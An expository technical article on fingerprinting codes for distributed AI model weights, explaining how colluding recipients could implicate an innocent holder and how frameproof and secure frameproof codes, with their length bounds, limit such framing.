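# Frameproof codes and colluding recipients who implicate an innocent holder of a fingerprinted model

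## How recipients of a marked model can implicate someone else

Fingerprinting means giving each recipient of a digital work a slightly different copy, so that the owner can trace a leaked copy to the person who received it. The differences are too small to spoil the work, and the owner records who received which copy. The idea is older than computers. Panoui recounts in *Wide-Sense Fingerprinting Codes and Honeycomb Arrays* how mathematicians once protected logarithm tables by changing the last digit of a few randomly chosen entries, which differed from copy to copy. Anyone who reprinted a table also reproduced its errors, so the owner could tell whose copy had been used.

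Researchers now apply the same idea to AI models. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts to determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model, modify it or post it online. A developer can avoid this risk by keeping the file and only answering queries over the internet, but some customers want the model on their own machines. Imran Siddique's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (Agentic AI Foundation, September 2026) describes an enterprise that wants an AI agent to work on sensitive records without the records leaving its premises, so the provider has to send its confidential weights to the customer. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) starts from a similar arrangement, in which a model owner sends each host a version with its own fingerprints and the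 host runs a service on it.

One such copy leaked in January 2024, when somebody posted a strong language model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" and mentioned that the copy carried a watermark. In the quoted statement, Mensch did not say whether each customer's watermark was different or how Mistral had found the employee. If each watermark was different, Mistral could have identified the customer simply by reading the watermark and looking up who had received it.

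It stops being simple when two customers work together.

### Why comparing copies exposes the marks

Someone with a single logarithm table cannot tell which digits the maker altered, but two people can compare their tables. Wherever the tables disagree, at least one of them has an altered digit. The two people can then print a third table and choose what to put in each of those places.

James Shaw and Dan Boneh turned this into a mathematical problem in *Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting for Digital Data* (1994), a Princeton technical report. They presented a short version at the Crypto conference in 1995 and published the journal version, *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, in 1998. Almost everyone who has since written about colluding recipients uses their terms or similar ones.

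A *mark* is one hidden symbol in a copy, usually a bit (0 or 1). The sequence of marks in a recipient's copy is their *codeword*, or fingerprint. The *codebook* lists every codeword and the recipient it belongs to. A *coalition* is a group of recipients who combine their copies, and its members are *colluders*. The *recovered word* is the sequence of marks that a tracer (the developer or an investigator working for them) reads from a leaked copy.

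A position in the codeword is *detectable* by a coalition if the colluders' copies differ there, and undetectable if their copies all have the same mark, because comparing them then reveals nothing. The *marking assumption*, as Boneh and Shaw stated it in 1995, is that a coalition can change marks only at its detectable positions. There the colluders can write a 0 or a 1, or make the mark unreadable, written as "?". A coalition's *feasible set* is all the words it can produce under this assumption.

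The assumption is that colluders can't find the marks their copies have in common, and can't destroy those marks without finding them. The first part seems right for a table of digits, but the second is true only within limits. A colluder could destroy all the marks by replacing every last digit in the table with a random one, though this would make the table worse. Li, Swarup and Jajodia (2005) concede in *Fingerprinting Relational Databases* that enough modification always destroys the marks in a database. So the assumption only makes sense for copies that are still good enough to be worth stealing.

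Authors differ on what colluders may write at a detectable position, and Panoui sorts the possibilities into four models. Suppose a mark can be 0, 1 or 2, and three colluders hold 10021, 20221 and 20021. Their copies differ in the first and third positions. If they can only reuse symbols that one of them has in that position, they can make four words. If they can also leave a mark unreadable, they can make nine. If they can write any of the three symbols, even one that none of them holds there, they can again make nine, or sixteen if they can also leave marks unreadable.

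Most of these distinctions disappear when the marks are bits. Wherever two colluders differ, one has the 0 and the other has the 1, so "symbols we hold" and "any symbol" mean the same thing. *Digital Fingerprinting Codes* (Barg, Blakley and Kabatiansky, 2003) shows that unreadable marks do not help the coalition escape. The tracer can read every "?" as a 0, which leaves the colluders no better off than if they had written the 0 themselves. The distinctions do matter for marks with more than two states, such as the label that an image classifier gives to a picture.

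### Three recipients and three marks

Suppose that a developer gives out three copies with three marks each. Recipient A holds 110, B holds 011 and C holds 111.

A and B compare copies and find that their marks differ in the first and third positions, while the middle mark is 1 in both. They can therefore change the first and third marks but not the middle one. If we ignore unreadable marks, their feasible set has four words.

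| Word that A and B release | Whose codeword it is | Tracer who looks for an exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | A's | accuses A, correctly |
| 011 | B's | accuses B, correctly |
| 111 | C's | accuses C, who had no part in it |
| 010 | nobody's | accuses no one |

A and B produce 111 by taking the first mark from A's copy and the third from B's. The leaked copy is then indistinguishable from C's. A and B have *framed* C, which means they have produced a copy whose marks lead the tracer to accuse a recipient outside the coalition.

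The other pairs cannot do this. The codewords of A and C differ only in the third position, so every word those two can make starts with 1, but B's starts with 0. The codewords of B and C differ only in the first position, so every word those two can make ends in 1, but A's ends in 0. A and B can implicate C because every mark in C's codeword also appears at the same position in A's or B's.

Suppose the developer instead gives A, B and C the words 100, 010 and 001. A and B differ in the first two positions and agree on a 0 in the last. C has a 1 there, so they cannot produce C's word. The same holds for the other two pairs, since each recipient has a 1 where everyone else has a 0. Boneh and Shaw called codes with this property frameproof.

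The possibility of framing matters even if no coalition ever tries it because, as Panoui points out, a recipient who leaked a copy can claim that somebody framed them. With the first set of codewords, C can make this claim about a leaked 111, and the developer cannot refute it. With the second set, the developer can reply that no pair of other recipients could have made C's word if the marking assumption holds.

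### What the tracer finds, and whom the tracer blames

A recovered word can belong to a colluder, an innocent recipient or nobody. If it belongs to a colluder, the tracer has found one guilty recipient but may have missed others. For example, if A and B release 110, which is A's word, B escapes blame. A coalition would normally prefer a word that belongs to nobody, since it usually only wants to avoid blame. Li and colleagues give an example with three buyers who hold 110, 101 and 011. If the buyers take a majority vote at each position, they get 111. If they fill the positions at random, they might get 100. None of them holds either word, but if the seller had given 111 to a fourth buyer, the majority vote would have framed that buyer unintentionally.

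When a tracer recovers a word that belongs to no recipient, the tracing rule determines who, if anyone, is accused. Li and colleagues' basic scheme accuses no one without an exact match. Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, instead accuse the recipient whose fingerprint agrees best with the recovered one, provided that the agreement passes a threshold. Some tolerance is hard to avoid because ordinary use damages marks, but it weakens the codewords' protection against framing. In the earlier example, where A, B and C hold 100, 010 and 001, A and B can release 000, which is one mark away from each codeword. A tracer who accuses the nearest recipient and breaks ties at random will then accuse C one time in three, although A and B never produced C's codeword. Staddon, Stinson and Wei (2000), in *Combinatorial properties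 of frameproof and traceability codes*, accordingly treat preventing framing as a weaker goal than tracing at least one colluder.

A *false accusation* occurs when the tracer names a recipient who took no part in the leak. Li and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen by chance. The tracer may find a valid fingerprint in data that never had one, or may find the wrong fingerprint in marked data, for example after some bits have flipped. Long codewords make both unlikely. With $N$ recipients and random codewords of $L$ bits, the chance of matching somebody's codeword by accident is at most about $N/2^L$, which is roughly one in 18 quadrillion for a thousand recipients and 64 bits.

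That number is no comfort against a coalition, because colluders do not flip bits at random. An outsider's codeword is beyond their reach only if there is some position where all the colluders have one mark and the outsider has the other. With random codewords and $c$ colluders, the chance of this at any one position is $1/2^c$, so the chance that it happens at none of the 64 positions, leaving the outsider exposed, is

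$$\left(1-2^{-c}\right)^{64}.$$

For two colluders this is about one in a hundred million. For five it is 13%, and for ten it is 94%.

The colluders also need to know the outsider's codeword. Ten colluders who can set nearly all of the 64 marks but have never seen the codebook can only guess, and they are about as unlikely to match the codeword as they would be by accident. Such a scheme relies almost entirely on the secrecy of the codebook to protect innocent recipients, and one careless employee can leak it. A frameproof code does not depend on that secrecy, because an outsider's codeword is not in the colluders' feasible set even if they know it.

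Experiments often don't separate accidental false accusations from deliberate framing. The evaluation of *NCorr-FP* (2025), a fingerprinting scheme for structured data, includes a false accusation rate, the number of innocent recipients accused divided by the number of all accusations. This is a sensible measure, but a low rate against colluders who only want to hide is weak evidence about colluders who try to match a chosen victim's marks.

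### From documents to weights

Colluders can *merge* several copies of a model by combining their weights into one model. Merging has no good equivalent for printed tables. With two copies, the simplest method is to average each weight with its counterpart in the other copy. Fei and colleagues stress that this takes essentially no computation. The merged model can still work well, and it may match no registered fingerprint or may point to someone who was not involved.

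The effect of averaging depends on how the developer wrote the marks. Suppose the developer writes a 1 by raising a chosen weight slightly and a 0 by lowering it by the same amount. Where two colluders have the same mark, the average keeps it in full. Where they differ, the changes cancel and the tracer finds neither a 0 nor a 1, so the mark is unreadable in Boneh and Shaw's sense. A and B, with 110 and 011, would get ?1?, which fits all three recipients equally well. Changing the proportions of the mixture does not get them to 111 either, because a larger share of A's copy turns the first mark into a 1 but the third into a 0, and a larger share of B's does the reverse. To frame C, they have to take the first marked weight from A's copy and the third from B's. In this idealised scheme, merging obeys the marking assumption, and plain averaging is a poor way to frame someone.

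Real schemes are messier, partly because of how the tracer reads the marks. In *white-box* reading, the tracer reads them from the suspect model's weights. In *black-box* reading, the tracer can only send queries and look at the answers. Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026) note in *BlackCATT* that white-box marks are more reliable and can hold more information, but that someone running a stolen model is unlikely to open its weights to inspection. For black-box reading, the developer trains each copy to give particular labels to chosen inputs, called triggers, and these labels serve as the marks. If A's copy labels the first trigger a cat and B's labels it a dog, the two copies differ at that position.

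Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues restate the marking assumption for such marks to require that the merged model's output for a trigger be one of the labels the developer assigned to the colluders. If both copies label a trigger "cat", the merged model must too. Averaging the copies' weights doesn't guarantee this, because it is not the same as averaging their outputs. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption does not always hold, and they count how often it fails. They are mainly concerned that failures destroy evidence and let colluders escape.

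If colluders can change a mark on which their copies agree, the result can be worse for an innocent recipient than lost evidence. Suppose A, B and C hold the codewords 100, 010 and 001. C is safe from A and B only because they cannot turn their shared final 0 into a 1. If merging their copies happens to flip that mark, or if they find a way to flip it on purpose, they can produce 001, and the proof that protected C no longer applies. Experiments therefore need to test, for each way of marking a model, whether marks in weights stay unchanged where the colluders' copies agree, as digits in a printed table do.

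## Boneh and Shaw's frameproof codes

If marks do stay unchanged wherever the colluders' copies agree, a developer can choose the codewords so that no coalition up to a given size can frame anyone. Boneh and Shaw call a code *c-frameproof* if no coalition of at most $c$ recipients can produce the codeword of somebody outside it. In symbols, let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of all codewords in the codebook, and let $F(W)$ be the feasible set of a coalition whose members hold the words in $W$. The code is $c$-frameproof if

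$$F(W)\cap\mathcal{C}=W\quad\text{for every }W\subseteq\mathcal{C}\text{ with }|W|\le c.$$

Colluders can always produce their own words by releasing one of their copies unchanged, so the code must prevent them from producing any other word in the codebook. If the marks are bits, this means that for every coalition of at most $c$ recipients and every recipient outside it, there must be a position where all the colluders have one mark and the outsider has the other.

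The guarantee holds even against colluders who have the whole codebook and choose their victim from it. It does require that they not know where in the file the marks are. Two colluders who both have a 0 in the third position may learn from the codebook that their victim has a 1 there. To write that 1, they would have to find the right place in the file, and comparing their copies does not reveal it.

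If the colluders could not see the codebook, long random codewords would be enough to prevent framing. But the codebook would have to stay secret for as long as the copies are in circulation, which would make it hard to use as evidence. A developer who accuses somebody has to show that the recovered word belongs to the accused, and anyone checking the accusation will ask to see the codebook.

### From one mark per recipient to a shorter code

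The simplest frameproof code gives each recipient a single 1 in a position of their own, as in the codewords 100, 010 and 001. It works against coalitions of any size, but it needs one mark for every recipient.

Boneh and Shaw build a shorter code from this single-1 code. They take a small set of $q$ symbols and write each symbol as a block of $q$ marks with a single 1. With three symbols, for example, the blocks are 100, 010 and 001. Each recipient gets a different sequence of $L$ symbols, and the developer replaces every symbol with its block, which makes $qL$ marks in total.

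Recipients now have to share symbols, because there are many more recipients than symbols. In a block where a colluder has the same symbol as the victim, the coalition can copy the victim's marks. The developer therefore has to choose the sequences so that a coalition cannot match the victim in every block. This is a job for an error-correcting code, which is a set of sequences chosen so that any two of them differ in many places. Let $D$ be the smallest number of places in which two of the sequences differ. Boneh and Shaw's condition is

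$$D>L\left(1-\frac{1}{c}\right).$$

This condition is enough to protect a victim from $c$ colluders. Each colluder's sequence differs from the victim's in at least $D$ places, so it agrees in at most $L-D < L/c$ places. Even if no two colluders match the victim in the same block, together they match the victim in fewer than $c\cdot L/c=L$ blocks. So in at least one block, no colluder has the victim's symbol. In that block, the victim has a 1 in a position where every colluder has a 0, and the colluders cannot change that 0 to a 1.

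It remains to find sequences that differ in enough places. Boneh and Shaw use $2c$ symbols and sequences of length $L=8c\log N$, where $N$ is the number of recipients and the logarithm is natural. Random sequences almost work. Two of them agree in about $L/2c$ places on average, which is half of what the condition allows. Some pairs will agree too often by bad luck, but such pairs are rare enough that a developer can draw $2N$ sequences, throw away one from each bad pair and still have $N$ left. Since each of the $8c\log N$ symbols takes up $2c$ marks, the length of the code is

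$$2c\times 8c\log N=16c^2\log N.$$

For 1,000 recipients and coalitions of up to five, this means ten symbols and 277 blocks, or about 2,800 marks. Any two recipients' sequences agree in at most 55 blocks, so five colluders can match a victim in at most 275 of the 277. The single-1 code is better for this many recipients, because it needs only 1,000 marks and works against coalitions of any size. For a million recipients, however, Boneh and Shaw's code needs about 5,500 marks, while the single-1 code needs a million. The length of Boneh and Shaw's code grows with the logarithm of the number of recipients, but doubling $c$ makes it four times as long.

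### How short a code can be

Much of that length comes from choosing the sequences at random. Tran, in *A tight bound for frameproof codes viewed in terms of separating hash families*, uses polynomials instead. For coalitions of five, the developer can give each recipient a different one of the $11^3=1{,}331$ polynomials of degree at most two with coefficients from 0 to 10, doing arithmetic modulo 11. A recipient's sequence consists of the polynomial's values at 0 through 10. Two different polynomials agree in at most two of these eleven places, because their difference is a polynomial of degree at most two and has at most two roots. Five colluders can therefore match a victim in at most ten places, so they cannot reproduce the victim's whole sequence. If the developer writes each value as a block of eleven marks with a single 1, 121 marks are enough for 1,331 recipients.

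In general, Tran evaluates polynomials of degree at most $d$ in $cd+1$ places, using $q$ symbols, where $q\ge cd$ is a prime or a power of a prime. This serves $q^{d+1}$ recipients. With $d=4$ and $q=23$, a code of 483 marks protects 6.4 million recipients against coalitions of five. The argument is still Boneh and Shaw's, applied to a better choice of sequences.

The polynomial codes lose their advantage when the number of recipients is very large, because their length grows roughly with the square of $\log N$. Dalai, Della Fiore and colleagues (2023), in *Bounds and Algorithms for Frameproof Codes and Related Combinatorial Structures*, proved that shorter codes exist in that case. They draw the marks at random, without blocks, make 1s rare, and delete words that cause trouble. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, a given position protects an outsider against five colluders one time in 32. If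 each mark is a 1 with probability one in six, this happens about one time in 15. Their formula gives about 470 marks for 1,000 recipients and 965 for a million. For coalitions of five, these codes are shorter than the polynomial codes only when the recipients far outnumber the world's population.

Developers need a practical way to find a good code as well as a proof that one exists. An earlier random method has a running time that includes $N$ raised to a power that increases with $c$, which makes it impractical beyond small coalitions. Dalai and colleagues also give an algorithm whose running time grows only as $N^2$ times the length of the code. It requires extra marks, roughly 1,700 for 1,000 recipients and 3,000 for a million, leaving aside a small constant that they do not specify.

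How much further could the length fall? Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Improved upper bounds for wide-sense frameproof codes*, proved that for $c\ge 3$ a code with $\ell$ marks can serve at most

$$\binom{\ell}{\left\lceil(\ell-c+1)/\binom{c}{2}\right\rceil}+c$$

recipients. For $c=5$, this rules out codes with fewer than 25 marks for 1,000 recipients and fewer than 45 for a million.

| Marks needed against coalitions of up to five | 1,000 recipients | 1,000,000 recipients |
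|---|---|---|
| Single-1 code | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Boneh and Shaw, random sequences | about 2,800 | about 5,500 |
| Dalai and colleagues, fast algorithm | about 1,700 | about 3,000 |
| Dalai and colleagues, existence only | about 470 | about 965 |
| Tran, polynomials written as single-1 blocks | 121 | 483 |
| No code can have fewer (Zhao and Zhang) | 25 | 45 |

So there may still be room for improvement by a factor of five or ten, but the dependence on coalition size is close to settled. Dalai and colleagues quote a lower bound on the number of bits proportional to $(c^2/\log c)\log(N/c)$, so any code that covers much larger coalitions must be much longer.

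### Marks with more than two states

A mark can have more than two states, which seems to let it carry more information. Whether this helps against framing depends on what the colluders can write where their copies differ. The *narrow-sense* rule limits them to symbols that one of them has in that position, while the *wide-sense* rule lets them write any symbol there. Chee and Zhang (2012), in *Improved Constructions of Frameproof Codes*, trace the narrow-sense definition to Fiat and Tassa, who credited Chor, Fiat and Naor with using it first. Zhao and Zhang attribute the wide-sense definition to Boneh and Shaw.

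The two rules can differ even for a single mark with three states, which is the smallest example. Suppose A holds 0, B holds 1 and C holds 2. Under the narrow-sense rule, A and B can write only 0 or 1, so they cannot frame C. Under the wide-sense rule, they notice that their copies differ and can write a 2, which frames C. A code that is frameproof in the wide sense is always frameproof in the narrow sense, but the reverse can fail. The two rules are the same when each mark has only two states.

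The difference becomes very large with more marks. Tran's polynomials give sequences of eleven symbols, and a developer whose marks have eleven states could write those sequences without turning them into blocks of bits. Under the narrow-sense rule, this would serve 1,331 recipients with eleven marks, which Tran proved is the maximum for that length and number of states. Under the wide-sense rule, Zhao and Zhang's results show that a code with eleven marks that withstands coalitions of five can serve at most eleven recipients, however many states each mark has. Writing each symbol as a block of bits takes eleven times as many marks but makes the code safe under both rules.

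Most of the progress on marks with many states concerns the narrow-sense rule. Dalai and colleagues found that, for $q$ states with $q$ no larger than $c$, codes exist whose length is proportional to $(c^2/q)\log N$, so doubling the number of states roughly halves the length. Liu, Ma and Shangguan (2024), in *Near optimal constructions of frameproof codes*, studied the case where the length $\ell$ and the coalition size $c$ stay fixed while $q$ grows. The number of recipients then grows as a constant times $q^{\lceil \ell/c\rceil}$. The exponent arises because colluders can split the $\ell$ positions into $c$ parts and each supply one part of the victim's word. To be safe, the victim needs a part that nobody else matches completely, and there are only about $q^{\lceil \ell/c\rceil}$ ways to fill in the longest part. Simon Blackburn found an upper limit on the constant in 2003 and asked whether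 codes could reach it. Liu and colleagues proved that they can, for every length and coalition size, but their construction is random and they leave open whether an explicit one can do as well.

Results for the wide-sense rule are much less encouraging. Zhou and Zhou (2020), in *Wide-Sense 2-Frameproof Codes*, tried the standard random methods for coalitions of two and did no better with more than two states than was already possible with bits.

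For marks in a model, which rule applies depends on what the attack can produce. Suppose a developer shifts a weight by zero, one or two small steps to write a 0, 1 or 2. Two colluders who hold 0 and 2 can average their copies and get a 1, which neither had. Averaging takes no skill, yet it would defeat a code that relies on the narrow-sense rule. The marking assumption that Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues use for image classifiers is also a narrow-sense rule. It requires the merged model to give a label that one of the colluders' copies gives. The rule does not hold for a trigger if two copies label it "cat" and "dog" and the merged model labels it "fox".

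Colluders can also be more limited than the narrow-sense rule assumes. Zhong, Huang and Zhang (2025), in *Quantitative frameproof codes and hypergraphs*, study coalitions that can write a symbol only if it appears in at least $s$ of the $c$ copies they combine. A majority vote among three copies is an example with $s=2$. For marks with many states, the exponent in the number of possible recipients rises from $\lceil \ell/c\rceil$ to $\lceil s\ell/c\rceil$. With eleven marks, five copies and $s=3$, it rises from three to seven. A developer should be cautious about relying on this increase, because it requires the colluders to vote when they could instead copy a mark from one member.

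### When one mark per recipient is the best possible

For short codes, the single-1 code serves as many recipients as possible. Shangguan, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *New Bounds For Frameproof Codes*, proved that a binary $c$-frameproof code with fewer than $c(c+1)/2$ marks cannot have more codewords than marks. Zhao and Zhang proved the same under the wide-sense rule for $c\ge 3$ and fewer than about $0.86(c-1)^2$ marks, with any number of states per mark. Their limit is higher when $c$ is at least six. They also proved that, from three marks up to their limit, the single-1 code is the only such code with as many codewords as marks, apart from versions that rename the symbols in some positions.

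The condition $c\ge 3$ matters because, with coalitions of two, the developer can add a fourth recipient with the word 111 to the code 100, 010 and 001. Any two of the original recipients both have a 0 in some position, so they cannot make 111, and a pair that includes the new recipient cannot make anyone else's word. But there is no position where all three original words agree, so those three recipients can make any word, including 111.

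Zhao and Zhang's proof restates the question in terms of sets. For a fixed recipient A, each other recipient has a list of the positions where their word differs from A's. If the code is frameproof and A colludes with $c-1$ others against an outsider B, there is a position where all the colluders have the same mark and B has a different one. That position is in B's list but in none of the other colluders' lists, so no list lies inside the union of $c-1$ others. Mathematicians call a family of sets with this property $(c-1)$-cover-free and have studied such families since the 1960s.

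In 1985 Erdős, Frankl and Füredi asked how many elements are necessary before an $r$-cover-free family can have more sets than elements. They conjectured that the answer is about $r^2$, and in a stronger version that it is at least $(r+1)^2$. In October 2026, Huang and Liu (2026) proved the weaker version in *The asymptotic Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture* by establishing a lower bound of $r^2+r+2$. Hu and Zhang (2026) then proved the stronger version the same month in *A proof of the strong Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture*.

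Hu and Zhang's argument is surprisingly short. Write each set as a row of 0s and 1s, with one column for each element. If there are more sets than elements, there are more rows than columns, so the rows are linearly dependent. This means that one can find two separate groups of sets, $P$ and $Q$, and give each set a positive weight so that both groups have the same total weight at every element. Every set in $P$ then lies inside the union of the sets in $Q$, and because the family is $r$-cover-free, it takes at least $r+1$ sets from $Q$ to cover it. Hu and Zhang prove that if covering a set takes $k$ others, whose weights sum to one, then

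$$k^2\le\sum_x\frac{1}{p_x},$$

where the sum runs over the elements $x$ of the covered set and $p_x$ is the total weight of the covering sets that contain $x$. When they add up this inequality over all the sets in $P$, the weights cancel and what remains is that there are at least $(r+1)^2$ elements.

Combined with Zhao and Zhang's result linking the two problems, this means that for $c\ge 3$ a code needs at least $(c-1)^2+2$ marks to serve more recipients than it has marks. (The trivial exception is a code with one mark, which serves two recipients.) The bound is close to the true minimum, since Shangguan and colleagues describe codes based on the points and lines of a grid that beat the single-1 code with about $c^2$ marks. For coalitions of five, the minimum is between 18 and 42 marks. Forty-two are enough because polynomials of degree at most one modulo 7, evaluated at six points, serve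 49 recipients.

This limits developers who can fit only a few dozen marks into a model. A 64-mark code that guarantees protection against coalitions of ten can serve at most 64 recipients, because serving more recipients than there are marks takes at least 83 marks. Random 64-bit codewords can serve far more recipients, but then ten colluders who know the codebook can usually frame a given recipient outside their group.

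### A forged word that is one mark away

Even when the marking assumption holds, a frameproof code only rules out exact copies of an outsider's codeword. In the 121-mark code, suppose that five colluders each match an innocent recipient in two blocks, with no two matching in the same block. Together they can reproduce the innocent recipient's marks in ten of the eleven blocks. In the eleventh, they cannot write the innocent recipient's 1, but they can fill the block with 0s as long as they do not all have the same symbol there.

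The colluders release a word that differs from the innocent recipient's codeword in one of 121 marks and from each of their own codewords in 17. The frameproof guarantee still holds because the released word is nobody's codeword. A tracer who requires an exact match therefore accuses no one, but one who allows for a single damaged mark accuses the innocent recipient.

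## Secure frameproof codes and recovered words that match nobody

A frameproof code may not help the tracer when the recovered word belongs to nobody, which is what colluders who want to hide would prefer. Suppose A, B, C and D hold 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001, the single-1 code for four recipients. A and B both have a 0 in the last two positions and can write a 0 in each of the first two, so they can release 0000. Any other pair can release the same word. The tracer learns that at least two people colluded, but everyone is equally suspect.

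The tracer would do better if A and B had averaged their copies. In the idealised scheme where a 1 raises a weight and a 0 lowers it, the average is ??00, where "?" means the colluders had both marks in that position. C has a 1 in the third position, where all the colluders had a 0, so C was not one of them. The fourth position rules out D in the same way, leaving A and B. This works for any frameproof code, because every outsider has a position where all the colluders have the other mark. *Strongly Separable Codes* (2014) credits Cheng and Miao with showing that frameproof codes make colluders traceable in multimedia files. But A and B can avoid being traced this way by choosing the mark for each position separately and releasing 0000.

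*Randomized Frameproof Codes* (2008) avoids recovered words that match nobody by adding a validation step that limits colluders to valid codewords. The tracer then accuses whoever holds the recovered codeword. A file of model weights has no such step, since anyone who has the file can run it.

### Keeping disjoint coalitions apart

Stinson, Tran van Trung and Wei (2000) proposed a stronger condition in *Secure frameproof codes, key distribution patterns, group testing algorithms and related structures*. A code is *c-secure frameproof* if no two disjoint coalitions of at most $c$ recipients can produce the same word. In symbols, for all sets of codewords $W$ and $W'$ with at most $c$ members each,

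$$W\cap W'=\emptyset\quad\Rightarrow\quad F(W)\cap F(W')=\emptyset.$$

If the second coalition is a single outsider, the condition means that the first coalition cannot produce the outsider's codeword. Every secure frameproof code is therefore frameproof. The reverse is false, because the single-1 code for four recipients is frameproof but not secure frameproof.

For marks that are bits, the condition requires a position where everyone in one coalition has a 0 and everyone in the other has a 1. Without such a position, the two coalitions would share a mark at every position, and both could release the word made of those shared marks. Codes with this property are called separating codes. Stinson and colleagues took the idea from work by Friedman, Graham and Ullman, and Chee and Zhang trace the study of separating systems back to Rényi in the 1960s. In Tran's terms, a frameproof code separates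 one recipient from $c$ others, and a secure frameproof code separates $c$ recipients from $c$ others.

Suppose the tracer lists every coalition of at most $c$ recipients that could have made the recovered word. The real coalition is on the list, and every other coalition on it includes at least one of the colluders, as Wang (2008) points out in *Codes and Cover-Free Families for Copyright Protection*. The other coalitions can also include innocent people, because the colluders can produce a word that one of them could have made together with an innocent person.

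This protection takes few marks against coalitions of two. Panoui reports explicit codes by Stinson and colleagues that need 225 marks for 2,401 recipients and 1,125 marks for 5.8 million. Larger coalitions require many more, because a position separates two coalitions of five only if all the members of one have a 1 there and all the members of the other have a 0. Even if half of all recipients have a 1 at a position, it separates only about one in 512 of the possible pairs of coalitions. A code that protects 1,000 recipients against coalitions of five therefore needs at least about 510 marks, and the simplest random method needs about 30,000. For a frameproof code, about 470 are enough. Against coalitions of ten, the same calculation gives a minimum of more than 500,000 marks.

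### Three suspects, one of them innocent

Suppose A holds 000, B holds 011, C holds 101 and D holds 110. There are three ways to split these four holders into two pairs.

| Split | Where the pairs differ |
|---|---|
| A and B against C and D | first mark: 0 for A and B, 1 for C and D |
| A and C against B and D | second mark: 0 for A and C, 1 for B and D |
| A and D against B and C | third mark: 0 for A and D, 1 for B and C |

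Each split has a position that separates the pairs, so the code is 2-secure frameproof. Wang gives the same code with every mark flipped: 100, 010, 001 and 111. It serves one more recipient than the single-1 code.

Now suppose the tracer recovers 001. A and B could have made it, because they share the first 0 and differ in the other two positions. So could A and C, who share the middle 0, and B and C, who share the final 1. D could not have made it with any one of the others. D shares a final 0 with A, a middle 1 with B, and a first 1 with C, and 001 has the opposite bit in each of those positions.

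If at most two people colluded, the tracer can clear D and conclude that two of A, B and C are guilty, but cannot tell which two from the word. Looking for the nearest codeword does not help, because 001 differs from each of their three codewords by one mark. A tracer who breaks the tie at random will accuse the innocent one a third of the time.

The colluders can choose who that innocent person is. A and B can release 001 to cast suspicion on C, or 010 to cast it on D. This is weaker than framing, since C's codeword never appears in the leaked copy, but C may still be blamed for A and B's leak.

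Stinson and colleagues proved that colluding pairs can never produce a worse outcome than this. Wang explains their argument with a graph in which a line joins any two recipients who together could have made the recovered word. In a 2-secure frameproof code, any two lines must share an endpoint. So either all the lines meet at one recipient, who must be guilty, or three lines form a triangle, as they do for A, B and C. In *Binary fingerprinting codes*, Fernández, Egorova and Kabatiansky (2015) call this a "bad triangle". Secure frameproof codes allow bad triangles but rule out what the paper calls a "bad pair", which is two disjoint pairs that can make the same word.

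All of this depends on the developer having correctly guessed the size of the largest coalition. If A, B and C collude, no position is the same in all three of their copies, so they can release 110, which is D's codeword. A tracer who assumes that at most two people colluded will be certain that D is guilty.

### Why no fixed binary code always finds a culprit

A longer code cannot eliminate the triangles. Boneh and Shaw proved that when two recipients can collude, no fixed binary code with three or more codewords lets the tracer identify a culprit every time.

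At each position, at least two of any three recipients X, Y and Z have the same mark. The *majority word* consists of these shared marks. For 000, 011 and 101, it is 001, the word that caused the problem above.

Any two of X, Y and Z can produce the majority word without the third. Where their copies agree, the mark they share is the majority mark, so they leave it alone. Where their copies differ, they have both marks between them and can write the majority one.

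Suppose the tracer accuses X on recovering this word. The accusation is false if Y and Z made the word. Accusing Y or Z has the same problem, and anybody else is innocent in all three cases. So whoever the tracer accuses, some pair of colluders can make the accusation false, and a tracer who accuses nobody has failed to identify a culprit. This holds for any code length, so adding marks makes no difference.

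The number of innocent suspects can grow with the size of the coalition. Stinson and colleagues extended the argument to $2c-1$ recipients, any $c$ of whom can produce the majority word of the whole group. With $c=5$, the tracer may face nine suspects and be unable to tell the four innocent ones from the five colluders. In a frameproof code, the majority word is never anyone's codeword, because otherwise five of the nine could frame its owner.

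Two colluders must know a third recipient's codeword to work out the majority word and cast suspicion on that person. Three colluders can compute their majority word from their own copies. Suppose the code is meant to withstand coalitions of three, and X, Y and Z release the majority of their marks. All three are guilty, yet each can correctly point out that the other two could have made the copy alone. Fernández and colleagues use a majority attack to explain why proof of guilt fails for coalitions of more than two, even if the developer picks the code at random. They suggest that the tracer settle for a small "net" of suspects. In the triangle of A, B and C, any two names include a colluder, but two of the three possible pairs also include the innocent person.

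Despite Boneh and Shaw's result, a tracer can avoid accusing anyone innocent by naming only the recipients who belong to every coalition of at most $c$ that could have made the word. If the marking assumption holds and the real coalition has at most $c$ members, it is one of these coalitions, so everyone named is guilty. This is true for any code, even one that is not frameproof, but a better code lets the tracer name someone more often. With a fixed binary code, there are always some words for which a tracer following this rule names nobody, and a developer who finds that unacceptable has to allow some chance of error, as randomised codes do.

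### What marks with more states allow

The majority argument fails if three recipients can have three different marks at the same position and colluders can write only marks that one of them has. Panoui's example, based on a construction by Hollmann, van Lint, Linnartz and Tolhuizen, is the four-recipient code with three of the 1s changed to 2s. A and B still hold 000 and 011, but C holds 102 and D holds 220.

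If the tracer recovers 001 now, B must be guilty, because nobody else has a 1 in the last position. B's partner might be A or C, but B belongs to every pair that could have made the word. The cautious tracer can always name somebody if the code has the *identifiable parent property*, or IPP. A code has this property if, for every word that a coalition of at most $c$ recipients can make, at least one recipient belongs to every such coalition that could have made it.

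An IPP code for more than $c$ recipients needs marks with more than $c$ states. Suppose each mark has at most $c$ states, and take any $c+1$ recipients. At every position, at least two of them have the same mark. Any $c$ of the $c+1$ recipients can make the word formed from these repeated marks, so no single recipient belongs to every coalition that could have made it. Boneh and Shaw's majority word is the case $c=2$.

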